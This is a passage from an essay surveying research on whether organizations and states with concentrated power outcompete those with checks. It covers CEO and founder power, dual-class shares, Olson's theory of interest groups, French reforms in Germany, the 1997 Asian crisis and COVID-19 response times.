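Later researchers have had trouble confirming the main result. Di Miceli da Silveira and Barros (2012), in *Concentration of Power and Corporate Performance Variability*, report that two American studies from 2008 used similar methods, but neither found the effect and one found the opposite. In their own sample of 204 French companies, those with more powerful leaders had less variable results. They suggest that a leader whose fortune is tied up in one company, or whose family has owned it for a long time, may avoid risks that a committee would take.

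Power may also increase variability only on the downside. The Irish Times' *Beware of powerful CEOs* describes a study in which companies with powerful chief executives had a greater risk of share price crashes than other companies, but no more upward jumps. Variability helps win a contest only if it includes exceptionally good results, so this finding would remove the main advantage that Sah's argument gives to concentrated power.

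Tang, Crossan and Rowe concluded in 2011 that dominant chief executives are risky, but that a powerful board limits the losses while leaving most of the potential for gains. They suggested that combining the two might be ideal. If they are right, the toughest competitor for a slow committee is a company with both a dominant chief executive and a powerful board.

### Average performance and the missing failures

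Adams and colleagues found no evidence that companies with powerful chief executives did worse on average. They also found that companies with founders in charge had a return on assets 1.7 percentage points higher, which is nearly a third of the sample average of 5.4%.

However, the researchers chose companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, and collected data on them back to 1992. The sample therefore includes a founder who built a small company into a giant by 1998 but omits one who bankrupted a large company in 1995. Adams and colleagues point out that this should make their finding on variability conservative, since the worst results are the most likely to be missing. But the same omission makes powerful leaders look better on average than they were.

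The effect can be large. In the earlier example, both kinds of organization average 0, but results have a standard deviation of 2 under one person and 1 with checks. If every organization that scores below −2 disappears, the survivors average about 0.58 under one person and 0.06 with checks. A researcher who saw only the survivors would conclude that powerful leaders do better, even though far more of their organizations failed.

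Other studies find that companies do well under their founders. Shekhar's *The Founder Effect* describes Rüdiger Fahlenbrach's research on 2,327 large American companies, 361 of them led by founders. A portfolio of those 361 would have outperformed the rest by nearly 11% between 1993 and 2002. *Founder-CEOs and Firm Value*, a master's thesis by Pettersson and Zymeri (2026), followed 1,578 American companies from 2010 to 2024 and found that investors valued founder-led companies more highly relative to their assets.

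These studies cover only companies that reached the stock market, so they leave out founders who failed earlier. *The Impact of Founder CEOs on Firm Growth* (Pardoe, 2025) uses thirty years of data on British companies, but only on those still listed in London at the end of 2018. Even a complete list of companies would have a similar problem, because boards and investors push out some founders who do badly. The success of the founders who remain in charge may therefore show that this selection works rather than that founders need more power.

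### Founder control as companies age

Founders can keep control of a listed company by issuing two classes of shares, one with more votes per share than the other. Suppose the car-seat company has 20 million shares with ten votes each and 80 million with one vote each. The founder owns all of the ten-vote shares and 10 million of the one-vote shares, which gives her 30% of the company and 75% of the votes. If she sells her one-vote shares, she owns 20% of the company but still has 71% of the votes.

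The gap between her share of the votes and her share of the company, which researchers call the wedge, has grown from 45 to 51 percentage points. A company jet that costs shareholders $10 million would have cost her $3 million before the sale but would cost her $2 million now, so she has more reason to buy one. This principal-agent problem gets worse as she sells more shares.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) matched 563 American companies that went public with two classes of shares to 563 that had only one. The companies in each pair were in the same industry, went public within two years of each other, and had similar assets and profitability. At the end of the first year, the average ratio of market value to book value was 3.20 for dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of 14%. The premium disappeared after about five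 years, and seven to nine years after going public the dual-class companies were valued lower than the others.

The average wedge grew from 16 points one year after the company went public to 26 points eight years later, according to *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (Cremers and colleagues, 2018), a summary of an earlier version. Companies whose wedge grew also lost more of their value.

The early premium was higher at companies where a founder was still in management, especially if the founder was relatively young. Cremers and colleagues think that extra votes may protect a founder with an unusual vision from impatient investors, and that this protection matters less once the founder has carried out the vision. But they also consider another explanation, that investors may have been so eager to buy into some companies that the owners could insist on keeping control, and that this enthusiasm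 later faded. The dual-class companies' sales grew no faster than the others' after they went public, so their higher prices did not reflect faster early growth.

Share prices measure what investors expect, not how well a company competes. Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, provide more direct evidence from American companies between 1971 and 2015. Young dual-class companies were at least as efficient as young companies with one class of shares, but as the dual-class companies matured, they fell behind in profit margins, innovation and labor productivity. Any advantage from founder control therefore seems to be temporary.

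Competition has done little to remove founder control that is no longer useful. Only about 20% of dual-class companies gave every share equal votes within a decade of going public. A founder who owns 20% of a company gets only a fifth of any increase in value from equal votes, but gives up control of the whole company. In 2020, dual-class companies made up 15% of new American listings and raised 60% of the money. Dual-class shares may be popular more because founders have bargaining power than because the companies perform well. Alchian's argument implies that a form of organization can be common because many people try it, even if it does not survive especially well.

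### Powerful chief executives in uncertain times

Even people who want checks in normal times may want one person in charge during a crisis. *Powerful CEOs in uncertain times* (Zheng, 2022) studied 2,732 listed American companies from 1999 to 2020. Its main measure of a chief executive's power was whether they also chaired the board. When an industry became more uncertain, boards became less likely to fire powerful chief executives relative to less powerful ones.

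This could mean either that boards valued powerful leaders more or that they found them harder to remove. Zheng favors the first explanation, because in uncertain times the companies did no worse under powerful chief executives, and the gap in pay did not widen. During the coronavirus stock market crash, between February 20 and March 20, 2020, shares in companies with powerful chief executives returned 2.8% more than other companies' shares. There was no such difference in the same weeks of 2019. Most decisions take longer than a month to affect profits, so this result mainly shows what investors expected.

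Zheng suggests that powerful chief executives can act faster because they need the board's approval less often. The drop in dismissals appeared only at companies whose directors also sat on many other boards, and such directors probably take longer to approve things. This is consistent with the claim that checks slow decisions, but the evidence is indirect because Zheng did not time any decisions. The drop also appeared only at companies that outsiders found hard to understand. Zheng attributes this to chief executives telling a friendly board more than a suspicious one, so in this case a weaker check might give the directors more information.

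Other research reaches the opposite conclusion about bad times. *CEO power and firm performance under pressure* examined industry downturns using data on 3,724 chief executives at 2,097 companies from 1992 to 2009. Companies with powerful chief executives lost more value in competitive industries, in industries that give managers a lot of discretion, and among innovative firms. One possible reason is that powerful chief executives get less independent advice, so they may decide quickly but badly. Di Miceli da Silveira and Barros also cite a 1993 study of 47 companies in which dominant chief executives did worse in turbulent environments than in stable ones. The pattern was stronger in computing, where managers have a lot of discretion, than in natural gas, where they have little.

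The result for competitive industries is especially important because the objection to pluralism is that competition favors concentrated power. *Tuck study shows firms can benefit from powerful CEOs* (The Dartmouth, 2018) describes research by Li, Lu and Phillips which found that powerful chief executives can benefit companies in competitive markets, and this supports the objection. Li and Phillips mention Steve Jobs at Apple as an example. But few companies have performed as exceptionally as Apple, and Adams and colleagues warn against designing corporate governance around isolated cases of extreme performance.

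These studies' results may differ partly because they cover different kinds of trouble. In a sudden panic, a company may need to cut spending or raise cash within days. In a long industry downturn, it has time to consult people, and a bad strategy may hurt it more than a slow decision. Neither result shows that one person should always control a company.

### Delegation in the Great Recession

A chief executive can have power over the board and still leave most decisions to managers lower down. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such delegation helped or hurt manufacturers in the 2008–2009 recession. One common view was that companies needed firm control from headquarters to make painful cuts, and another was that the managers closest to customers could adapt faster.

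In the summer of 2006, before the recession, interviewers phoned plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers. They asked how much a manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on new products, sales and marketing, and hiring. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers did not know how well the companies were doing. The analysis covered 1,330 companies in ten countries. Aghion and colleagues also used a US census survey of about 8,800 plants, which asked similar questions.

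In industries whose exports fell, sales dropped by 8.2% a year at companies that delegated more than average and by 11.8% at those that delegated less. The gap among the American plants was almost the same size. In industries whose exports held up, delegation made almost no difference. Productivity showed the same pattern, so companies with more delegation were not just protecting sales at the expense of efficiency. The pattern did not appear in the years before the recession, which makes it less likely that delegating companies in the worst-hit industries were better all along.

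Delegation seems to have helped by letting companies adapt to changing demand. It helped most in industries where companies started adding and dropping products more quickly, and gave little protection where exports fell but products changed no faster. Delegating decisions about products and marketing also mattered more than delegating decisions about hiring and investment. But the study covers only manufacturers, and Aghion and colleagues write in the published version (2021) that delegation is the wrong choice in many environments.

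This is not evidence for vetoes, because delegation lets a plant manager act without asking headquarters, for example by switching a production line from car seats to strollers. A veto forces someone to wait for another person's consent. A company can have both, either or neither.

The survey's question about how much a manager could invest without permission partly measured whether headquarters had a veto. The companies that did badly were those whose plant managers most often had to wait for approval from headquarters. This supports the claim that required approvals hurt companies when conditions change quickly, but it counts against the idea that concentrating authority solves the problem.

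A company can also delegate a great deal without becoming pluralistic. Its plant managers may all be pursuing the same goal, such as maximizing one owner's profit, and headquarters can usually take back the authority it gave them. Pluralistic organizations can delegate too, if the groups that share power agree on which decisions they will leave to someone else.

Companies in the worst-hit industries also delegated more after the shock. This is reform rather than elimination, since the same companies changed how they worked.

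### Which companies survived

Companies with higher share prices and better sales are not necessarily more likely to survive, and far fewer of these studies measured survival. Cremers and colleagues compared companies that went public between 1995 and 2019 and still had a founder in management with those that did not. About 65% of the companies with a founder in management survived for at least five years and 44% for at least eight, compared with 55% and 34% of the others.

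In this sample, 46% of companies had a founder in management when they went public. At these survival rates, those companies would make up about 52% of the ones still listed eight years later. But a company can't keep its founder forever or hire another one, so much of what selection favors here disappears when the founder leaves. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that corporations pass on little of their character.

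Young companies whose founder dies are less likely to survive than similar companies whose founder lives, but this does not isolate the effect of the founder's power, because a death also takes away the founder's knowledge and contacts. Dual-class shares are a better test, because they give the people in charge more votes without necessarily changing who those people are. In the same sample, dual-class companies survived for eight years more often than other companies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

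In their 2018 summary, Cremers and colleagues reported higher survival rates for dual-class companies, but also found that fewer of them were acquired. Companies leave the stock market when they are bought as well as when they fail. A founder with most of the votes can refuse a generous offer, which keeps the company independent without making it any better at competing.

Evidence on companies that closed is more relevant. *Are founder-CEOs resilient to crises?* followed new Japanese companies founded between 2003 and 2010. Those still run by a founder were less likely to liquidate than those run by a successor, especially during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. Founders may handle crises better or be more reluctant to give up, or they may tend to hand over companies that are already in trouble.

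Aghion and colleagues counted bankruptcies among 2,663 companies between 2007 and 2011. In the industries that the recession hit hardest, companies that delegated more were less likely to go bankrupt. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on sales, because a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time if delegation made no difference.

The survival data therefore give some support to keeping founders in charge and letting local managers act on their own, but much less to the claim that competition eliminates companies with internal checks. Nearly all the listed companies in these studies had a board, outside shareholders and lenders, so even the most powerful chief executives faced some checks. A better test would follow companies from their founding, record who could block which decisions, and count bankruptcies separately from takeovers.

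## Tests of Olson's theory that interest groups slow stable societies

A company in which too many people can block decisions may go bankrupt or be bought. Countries seldom disappear, so interest groups have much longer to accumulate inside them. Mancur Olson, whose work Fukuyama draws on for his account of lobbying, based a theory of economic decline on this accumulation in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Olson argued that stable societies gradually accumulate distributional coalitions, groups that seek a larger share of existing income for their members. As they do, he argued, their economies grow more slowly and become worse at adopting new technology, a condition he called institutional sclerosis.

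### Why narrow groups gain from waste

The argument starts with free riding. If a lobby wins a tariff on tires, every tire maker benefits, including those that paid nothing for the lobbying. Suppose five tire makers would each gain $20 million a year and 100 million drivers would each lose $2. The drivers lose twice as much in total, but no driver has a reason to spend even an afternoon fighting the tariff. Any one tire maker would pay for a $10 million campaign by itself if it had to.

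Large groups can usually organize only if they reward members or punish people who stay out. The Illinois Farm Bureau, which lobbied for farm subsidies, attracted farmers with cheap car insurance, according to Econlib's biography of Olson. It can take decades for a group to have both the right opportunity and an able leader. In *Why both the right and the left have failed*, a short article in Resources based on the book, Olson gives the example of the young Jimmy Hoffa, who organized warehouse workers into a union on a hot day when a large shipment of ripe strawberries had to go out immediately. Groups tend to last once they exist, because their officers want to keep their jobs and power. A country that avoids violent upheaval therefore accumulates groups.

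A small group can gain from a policy even if society loses far more. Suppose national income is $1 trillion and a group's members earn 1% of it. They lobby for a regulation that transfers $100 million a year to them from everyone else, but also reduces national income by $5 billion because it keeps out cheaper competitors. If people bear this loss in proportion to their incomes, the members lose $50 million and come out $50 million ahead. They would gain as long as the regulation reduced national income by less than $10 billion, a hundred times the transfer.

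The same group has little reason to seek policies that help everybody. If a reform would raise national income by $5 billion, its members would get only $50 million of it, so they would not pay for a $60 million campaign. Olson therefore expected groups to fight over shares of income much more often than they promote growth, and he thought these fights would destroy more than the groups gained.

Olson called an organization encompassing if its members made up a large part of society. If the members earned half of national income, they would bear half the cost of a policy that favored them. A regulation that brought them $100 million but cost society $5 billion would therefore cost them $2.5 billion. They would gain from a transfer only if it cost society less than twice what they received. Olson used this idea to explain why Sweden grew well even though it had stayed out of World War II and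 kept its powerful unions. Nearly all of its unionized manual workers belonged to one big organization.

The reasoning also applies inside a company. *How rich countries die* (Greenspun, 2009) compares a union that represents all of a company's workers with one that represents only 10% of them. If wages make up half of the company's costs, doubling its members' pay raises those costs by 50% for the first union, which may bankrupt the company, but only by about 5% for the second. So the danger of a veto depends partly on how much of the damage its holder bears. The executives in Eisenhardt's study would all have suffered if their company failed, which may be one reason their open disagreements did so little harm.

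### Germany, Japan and Britain

Olson's best-known evidence contrasted Germany and Japan with Britain after the Second World War. Totalitarian governments and the Allied occupation had destroyed many interest groups in Germany and Japan, and both economies then grew extremely fast. Britain had gone longest without an invasion or revolution, and it grew more slowly than any other developed democracy. Olson also cited South Korea and Taiwan, where Japanese colonial rulers had prevented independent organizations from forming.

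A simpler explanation is that destroyed economies catch up quickly. A country that has lost its factories but not its engineers gets a lot out of each new machine. Suppose output is proportional to the cube root of capital, a common rough approximation. If a war destroys half the capital, output falls by about 21%, and an extra dollar of investment then adds 59% more output than it did before the war. The country will grow unusually fast until it has rebuilt, whatever has happened to its unions and cartels.

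The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict a boom followed by a slowdown. New interest groups form during the same decades that the economy finishes rebuilding. Japan's slow growth since the early 1990s fits either explanation.

Olson thought the ruined institutions mattered, not the ruined cities. In his favor, Britain began to fall behind in the 1880s and 1890s, when none of its rivals was rebuilding after a world war. In *The varieties of Eurosclerosis* (1995), he also pointed out that incomes in different countries had not converged as older growth theory implied. This is a good objection to the idea that poor countries catch up automatically. But Germany and Japan in 1945 had skilled workers and experienced companies, which most poor countries lack.

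The United States also fits the theory poorly. It has gone without an invasion or a civil war for much longer than Germany or Japan, yet its output per person has grown faster than theirs since 2013.

### What more than fifty tests found

Three countries are too few to test the theory conclusively, and other researchers have studied many more. Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, reviewed more than 50 works and concluded that they generally supported Olson, but "certainly not universally." Statistical comparisons and case studies of single countries supported the theory about equally often. The results did not depend systematically on whether the work appeared in an economics or a political science outlet, or on which side of the Atlantic its authors worked.

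This is weaker support than it sounds, because the theory has several steps and most of the tests covered only some of them. Heckelman notes that only a handful directly tested whether stable societies accumulate more groups. Many others related a country's stability to its growth without measuring groups, but long-stable countries may grow more slowly only because they had no war damage to repair. Many of the tests also compared the same American states or overlapping sets of countries, so there are far fewer than 50 independent confirmations.

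Olson's own statistics have this problem. He measured the age of each US state from statehood or, for the former Confederate states, from the end of the Civil War. Older states had more union members and slower income growth. But the South was also poorer than the North, so it had more room to catch up.

Even if interest groups do accumulate, stability may not be the cause. Bischoff (2003), in *Determinants of the increase in the number of interest groups*, points out that economic development could also increase their number. Richer people can afford more associations, and a more complex economy has more trades to represent.

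Studies that count groups directly are more informative. *Special-Interest Groups and Growth* (Wilson, Coates and Heckelman, 2007) used counts from 86 countries, most of them at two points in time. Countries with more groups had slower growth in capital and productivity. But these counts don't measure how encompassing each group is, which is central to the theory. A country with one giant union federation would have the same count as a country with one small guild.

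More interest groups may also make growth steadier. Heckelman and Wilson (2014), in *Interest Groups and the “Rise and Decline” of Growth*, found that growth was less volatile in countries with more groups. This fits Sah's conjecture that results vary less when more people share power, although lobbying is different from holding a veto.

Results for the American states conflict. Virginia Gray and David Lowery measured interest groups there more thoroughly than Olson had and found effects quite different from those he expected. Paul Brace and Youssef Cohen replied that this analysis had misjudged what drives state growth, and the four debated it in *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?*. The choice of groups also matters. Unger and Van Waarden (1999), in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth*, complain that researchers have written mainly about trade unions, although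 Olson clearly also had cartels and trade associations in mind.

Later reviews have been more skeptical than Heckelman's. LSE (2019) called tests based on government spending and investment "very mixed" and suggested that countries may be too different to compare in one data set. Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, tested statistically whether the design of earlier studies had influenced their findings. Hager concluded that the theory is too complex for econometrics alone and that a proper test must also examine a country's institutions. This limitation weakens the evidence from the successful tests as well as from some of the failed ones.

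### German territories under French rule

The French army abolished entrenched privileges in some parts of Germany but not others, which allows a sharper test. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) studied 19 German territories, eight of which came under French rule for three to 19 years after 1792. The French abolished guilds and serfdom, reformed landholding, and introduced a civil code that made everyone equal before the law. In Cologne and Aachen, guild restrictions had significantly delayed the use of new spinning and weaving machines.

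France chose which territories to occupy for military and ideological reasons, not because they seemed likely to industrialize. This makes it less likely that the reformed territories were simply the most promising ones. Acemoglu and colleagues measured prosperity by the percentage of people living in cities of more than 5,000. These are the averages for territories west of the river Elbe:

| Year | Under French rule | Not under French rule | Gap in percentage points |
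|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| 1875 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 6.5 |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 8.0 |

After adjusting for lasting differences between territories, they estimated that 19 years of French rule raised urbanization by about 12 percentage points by 1900. They found no sign of a benefit in 1850, 35 years after the French had left. They argued that the benefit came later because open markets mattered most once industrial technology spread across the continent, in the second half of the century.

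The statistical evidence is not strong. If French rule had made no difference, an estimate at least as far from zero as the one for 1900 would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for 1850, 1875 and 1900 together, but not if small territories count as much as large ones. On average, the occupied territories were also already pulling ahead between 1750 and 1800, too early for the reforms to explain most of that gain.

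Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argue that Acemoglu and colleagues got many reform dates wrong, and they correct 31 of the 57. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues treated Westphalia as lacking a modern civil code from 1815 to 1900, but Kopsidis and Bromley reply that Prussia, which took over Westphalia, never restored the old legal order. They also leave out serfdom, which had largely disappeared from western Germany before the French arrived.

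These corrections remove most of the difference between the two groups. With the original dates, the average reform had been in force for 32 years by 1850 in the occupied territories, but only 16 years in the unoccupied territories west of the Elbe. With the corrected dates, the figures are 33 and 28.5 years.

Kopsidis and Bromley also argue that French rule was too brief to matter, and say that only 5% of Germans lived under it for more than six years. Their own population table puts the figure at about 14%. They mistook the long-occupied territories' share of the whole population for those territories' share of the occupied population.

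Kopsidis and Bromley attribute the industrial boom to coal. France had ruled the Rhineland and Mark (in the Ruhr area), two of the three territories that became major coal producers. Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results without Mark, but this does not rule out coal's effect in the Rhineland. However, Kopsidis and Bromley's statistical model uses the share of people working in agriculture to help explain urbanization. That share falls when a region industrializes for any reason, so the model cannot show that coal was the cause.

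More detailed data have since further weakened the case for French reforms. In *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, Edwards (2021) examined 447 Prussian counties, 238 of which had been under French control. Nearly all the occupied counties were in the west, which was more economically advanced before the invasion. For example, a mechanized spinning plant opened in the Rhineland in 1784, about a decade before the French took firm control there. After allowing for differences between east and west and between regions, Edwards found no benefit from French rule.

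Acemoglu and colleagues had also controlled for how far east each territory lay, and their estimate grew. But data on 447 counties make it much easier to separate the effects of location and occupation than data on 13 territories. Edwards grants that the civil code and the early end of the guilds may have helped the Rhineland somewhat.

If the critics are right, Germany is weak evidence that conquest brings growth, but good evidence that a country can reduce the power of entrenched groups without a long occupation. Prussian officials had debated ending serfdom and deregulating the economy since the late eighteenth century, and they acted after France defeated Prussia in 1806. They formally abolished serfdom in 1807 and opened most occupations to everyone in 1810. Military competition seems to have prompted the reforms, but Prussia carried them out itself.

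### Guilds and courts

The distributional coalitions in Olson's theory seek transfers for their members, whereas a check may be designed to protect the public, so the theory does not imply that a country grows faster when fewer people can block things. For example, a guild that keeps newcomers out of weaving is a distributional coalition, but a court that holds a nobleman to the same contract as a weaver is a check on the nobleman. The French abolished guilds but also set up commercial courts, beginning with one in Aachen in 1794, so even if their reforms as a whole helped, that would not show that removing checks helps.

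The postwar comparison has the same problem. Britain, Olson's example of a society slowed by interest groups, had few constitutional veto points. West Germany's 1949 constitution created a strong constitutional court and gave the states a chamber that could block many federal laws, yet the country boomed. If constitutional checks were the main cause of slow growth, Britain should have done better than West Germany.

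Many institutions both protect the public and raise their members' incomes. Suppose the law lets only licensed engineers approve car seats. This keeps dangerous seats off the market, but if the engineers' association also limits the number of licenses, the limit keeps their fees high. If the government abolished the limit and kept the safety review, a count of veto points would not change.

A shock can destroy political and legal checks along with interest groups. The Nazi government abolished independent unions, but it also destroyed parliamentary government and the independence of the courts, which West Germans had to rebuild deliberately. Olson expected countries that had lost their distributional coalitions to grow quickly only "after a free and stable legal order is established."

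Whether the French reforms lasted after the French left Germany also depended on who took power. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers returned and reversed most of the reforms. In the Rhineland, a new elite that had benefited from the French legal codes fought successfully to keep them.

South Korea and Taiwan are harder to interpret, because both grew fast for decades under authoritarian governments with few checks. In his last book, *Power and Prosperity* (2000), Olson suggested how this could happen. A ruler who takes 30% of everyone's income in taxes loses 30 cents whenever output falls by a dollar, and so has some of the incentives of an encompassing organization. But a ruler who expects to lose power soon has an incentive to take as much as possible now. Olson thought that any autocracy would sooner or later get such a ruler, so autocracy is not a reliable way to end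 sclerosis.

### The cost of a shock, and cheaper methods

Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that French rule involved plunder and great suffering, and that faster growth later would not prove that people were better off. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people. Even in economic terms, the gains from a shock can take decades to make up for the losses. Suppose a war halves a country's income, but the loss of its interest groups then raises annual growth by one percentage point. The country will need about 70 years to reach the income it would have had without the war. By then, according to Olson's theory, new groups will have formed.

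Olson preferred freer trade. A guild could keep competitors out of its own town, but once people were free to buy goods from outside, industry grew in the countryside and in new towns that no guild controlled. He used this to explain growth in Germany after its states formed a customs union in 1834, and in Japan after Western powers limited its tariffs to 5%. Kopsidis and Bromley agree that the customs union made the old market restrictions in Germany irrelevant. Competition did defeat groups with the power to block, but the winners were many independent producers rather than one single-minded organization.

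Trade can also weaken checks that protect the public, but an importing country can prevent this by requiring every car seat, domestic or foreign, to pass the same crash test. Domestic manufacturers then have to compete with foreign ones, but the test still protects children.

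## Crises, wars and the survival of states with many vetoes

A country can live with slow growth for decades, but a bank run, an epidemic or an invasion may leave it only days to act. If checks delay decisions, they should do the most harm in such emergencies. An invasion can also end a state, which slow growth rarely does.

### The Asian financial crisis

In July 1997 Thailand ran out of the reserves it had used to support its currency, the baht, and investors began pulling money out of the whole region. In *Institutions and Investors*, MacIntyre (2001) compared how four Southeast Asian governments responded. He counted each country's veto players, the people or groups who must formally agree before policy can change.

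| Country | Veto players | Credit rating in September 1996 (out of 100) | Fall in investment, 1996–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | One person, the president | 71 | Extreme |
| Malaysia | One group, the ruling party's leaders | 80 | Severe |
| Philippines | Three: the president and both houses of Congress | 62 | Least severe |
| Thailand | At least six coalition parties | 77 | Severe |

In MacIntyre's account, investors face two dangers: policy rigidity, when a government cannot make changes it wants to make, and policy volatility, when it switches abruptly from one policy to another. Adding a veto player makes volatility less likely but rigidity more likely, so the risk to investors should follow a U-shaped curve, lowest at a moderate number of veto players.

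In Thailand, vetoes within the governing coalition made policy rigid. In March 1997 the finance minister and the head of the central bank gave ten weak finance companies 60 days to raise more capital. Several senior members of the government had interests in these companies and blocked the plan, so the central bank supported them instead. In June a new finance minister suspended 16 companies, but the second-largest party in the coalition kept them from being closed or merged. By late July the 16 had received emergency loans worth about 10% of Thailand's annual output. The prime minister could have overruled his partners only by risking the collapse of his government, which fell in November.

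The Thai parties hardly differed in ideology. They took different positions mainly to extract favors in return for their consent, much as the Oxford students held out for a larger share when decisions had to be unanimous.

Indonesia acted faster than any of the others at first. It let its currency float in August, raised interest rates sharply and froze all government spending for two weeks. By the end of October it had agreed to a rescue package of up to $23 billion from the International Monetary Fund, and it soon closed 16 banks. But President Suharto then approved 15 big construction projects that the government had just postponed or put under review. His second son lost a bank in the closures and promptly took over another. In November the central bank, which had kept the banks very short of cash, began supplying them with large amounts of it. The currency had lost 54% of its value by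 the end of the year, and the economy shrank by 13% in 1998.

Malaysia's policy also changed direction repeatedly. Prime Minister Mahathir blamed foreign speculators and spent public money to support share prices. In December 1997 his finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, cut the budget by 18%. By mid-1998 the two men were pursuing opposite policies. That ended when Mahathir cut Malaysia off from international currency markets and fired Anwar the next day. One businessman complained of "a lot of risk that's not quantifiable because of the flip-flops."

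In the Philippines, President Ramos could spend less than Congress had approved without anyone's consent, so he cut departments' spending on everything except staff by 25%. Other measures took longer. Congress did not pass a tax reform until December 1997, and the Supreme Court struck down a law deregulating the oil industry, so Congress had to pass a new one in early 1998. Investors seem to have tolerated these delays. The Philippines had the lowest credit rating of the four countries before the crisis, but it was the only one whose rating did not fall sharply.

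Four countries are too few to establish a U-shaped curve, especially since MacIntyre developed the theory from the same cases. He says that "nothing can be strongly demonstrated here." The Philippines also had less short-term foreign debt, partly because it had returned to international capital markets only in 1993. But Malaysia and Indonesia had looked healthy before the crisis, so their condition then does not easily explain why they did so badly.

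The comparison supports the claim that vetoes slow decisions, but not the claim that a single decision-maker does better in a crisis. Suharto could act within a day, but investors fled because he could reverse his decisions just as quickly. His was also the only one of the four political systems that the crisis destroyed. He resigned in May 1998 after mass protests, and Indonesia became a democracy with more veto players than before.

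### How quickly governments acted on COVID-19

The pandemic confronted nearly every government with the same threat within a few weeks, which allows much larger comparisons. However, most of this research classifies countries by how democratic they are, so it tests the effects of vetoes only indirectly. A democracy may have few vetoes or many. Cronert (2022), in *Precaution and proportionality in pandemic politics*, reports a correlation of 0.60 between an index of democracy and an index of constraints on the government.

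*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) studied how soon 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, introduced nationwide measures such as closing schools and banning public events. The study covered the period up to March 30, 2020. Each extra point on a 100-point democracy index lowered the daily rate of adoption by about 6%. A country nine points more democratic than another, a typical difference in this group, would therefore adopt measures at a little under 60% of the other's rate.

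Most of the delays must have been short, since nearly 80% of the countries introduced the same four measures within two weeks in March. The evidence that democracy made a difference is also borderline, because a result this strong would occur about 5% of the time if it made none. The example of other countries had a clearer effect. Each time a country in the same region adopted a measure, the adoption rate rose by about 32%, and more democratic countries responded more to their neighbors.

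Other researchers also found that democracies were slower to respond to COVID-19. *Rights and Deaths* (Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski, 2020) found that the most solidly democratic countries were especially slow, but that many democracies took the same measures as autocracies once the threat of death was severe enough. *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022) covered 173 countries through October 2021 and found that democracies introduced restrictions more slowly and made them milder.

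The best estimate of the delay in days comes from *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission* (Summan and Nandi, 2021). Among countries that acted within 45 days of their first case, the more democratic half took an average of 18.5 days to close schools, ban travel or impose a lockdown, compared with 15.5 days for the less democratic half. Measured from the tenth case, the gap was only 1.4 days. If infections double every three days, a three-day delay means that twice as many people will have caught the disease by the time the measure begins.

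But democracy may not have caused the delay, because it no longer had a clear effect once Summan and Nandi adjusted for income, population, preparedness and other differences. Countries that were better prepared for a pandemic waited 22 days, compared with 10 for the rest, perhaps because their hospitals could cope with more patients.

Cronert reached the opposite conclusion about democracy. He compared up to 170 countries, adjusting for caseload, region and government effectiveness. A country about as democratic as Chile closed its schools 8 to 11 days sooner than one about as democratic as Turkey, while countries with more effective governments closed them later. Cronert argues that this is because elected politicians fear blame for deaths and want to act at once, while professional health agencies prefer to start with less disruptive measures such as testing and tracing. Sebhatu and colleagues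 did not adjust for government effectiveness, so if he is right, rich democracies may have looked slow because they had capable civil services.

Sebhatu and colleagues counted only nationwide measures, whereas Cronert also counted schools closed by regional governments. If every state in a federation closes its schools within a week but the national government never issues an order, the federation looks very slow by the first method and quick by the second. A governor who can close schools without national approval resembles an evaluator in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. Dividing power among several governments can therefore speed up a response as well as delay it.

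It is not clear that slower governments lost more lives. *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality*, an early analysis, found that a state's capacity to carry out policy explained deaths better than its accountability to citizens did. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, reports that later results conflict. Achim and colleagues found that more democracy went with less spread of the disease in high-income countries but more in low-income ones. Annaka found that authoritarian countries did not necessarily have fewer deaths, and that countries with more transparent data reported more deaths. Comparisons based on reported deaths make governments that hide deaths look more successful than they were.

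### Noticing an emergency and preparing for it

Decision speed leaves out the time before anyone in power admits there is a problem. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats*, Stasavage argues that autocracies are weakest at this stage. Chinese authorities suppressed early news of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, which let the virus spread. Once they decided to act, they locked down the city on January 23, 2020, without having to worry about protests or a court challenge.

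Stasavage finds the same pattern a thousand years ago. When drought ruined the rice crop in the Yangtze Valley in 1012, the Chinese emperor sent 30,000 bushels of a drought-resistant variety and officials to teach farmers how to grow it. During a famine in 862, an earlier emperor went on taking food from two starving provinces to feed his armies. Edward II could not have ignored the English famine that began in 1315, but he could not do much about it because he shared power with barons and towns and had very few officials.

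Taiwan and South Korea avoided this tradeoff in 2020 because they had prepared. After earlier outbreaks, they had passed laws and built systems for testing people and tracing their contacts, and both contained the virus without lockdowns like those in Western democracies. A country that debates its emergency plan before an emergency can keep its checks and still act quickly. But it is hard to get anyone to pay for the plan. Stasavage cites American evidence that voters reward politicians for disaster relief, but no evidence that they reward them for prevention.

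A government with many checks can also suspend some of them temporarily. The Roman Republic appointed dictators who each dealt with a single emergency and then resigned, and this seems to have worked well for about three centuries. Germany's constitution of 1919 let the president rule by decree in an emergency, and Hitler used that power to become a dictator in 1933. Taiwan and South Korea granted much narrower powers, with time limits and oversight by courts or legislatures.

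### Whether democracies lose wars

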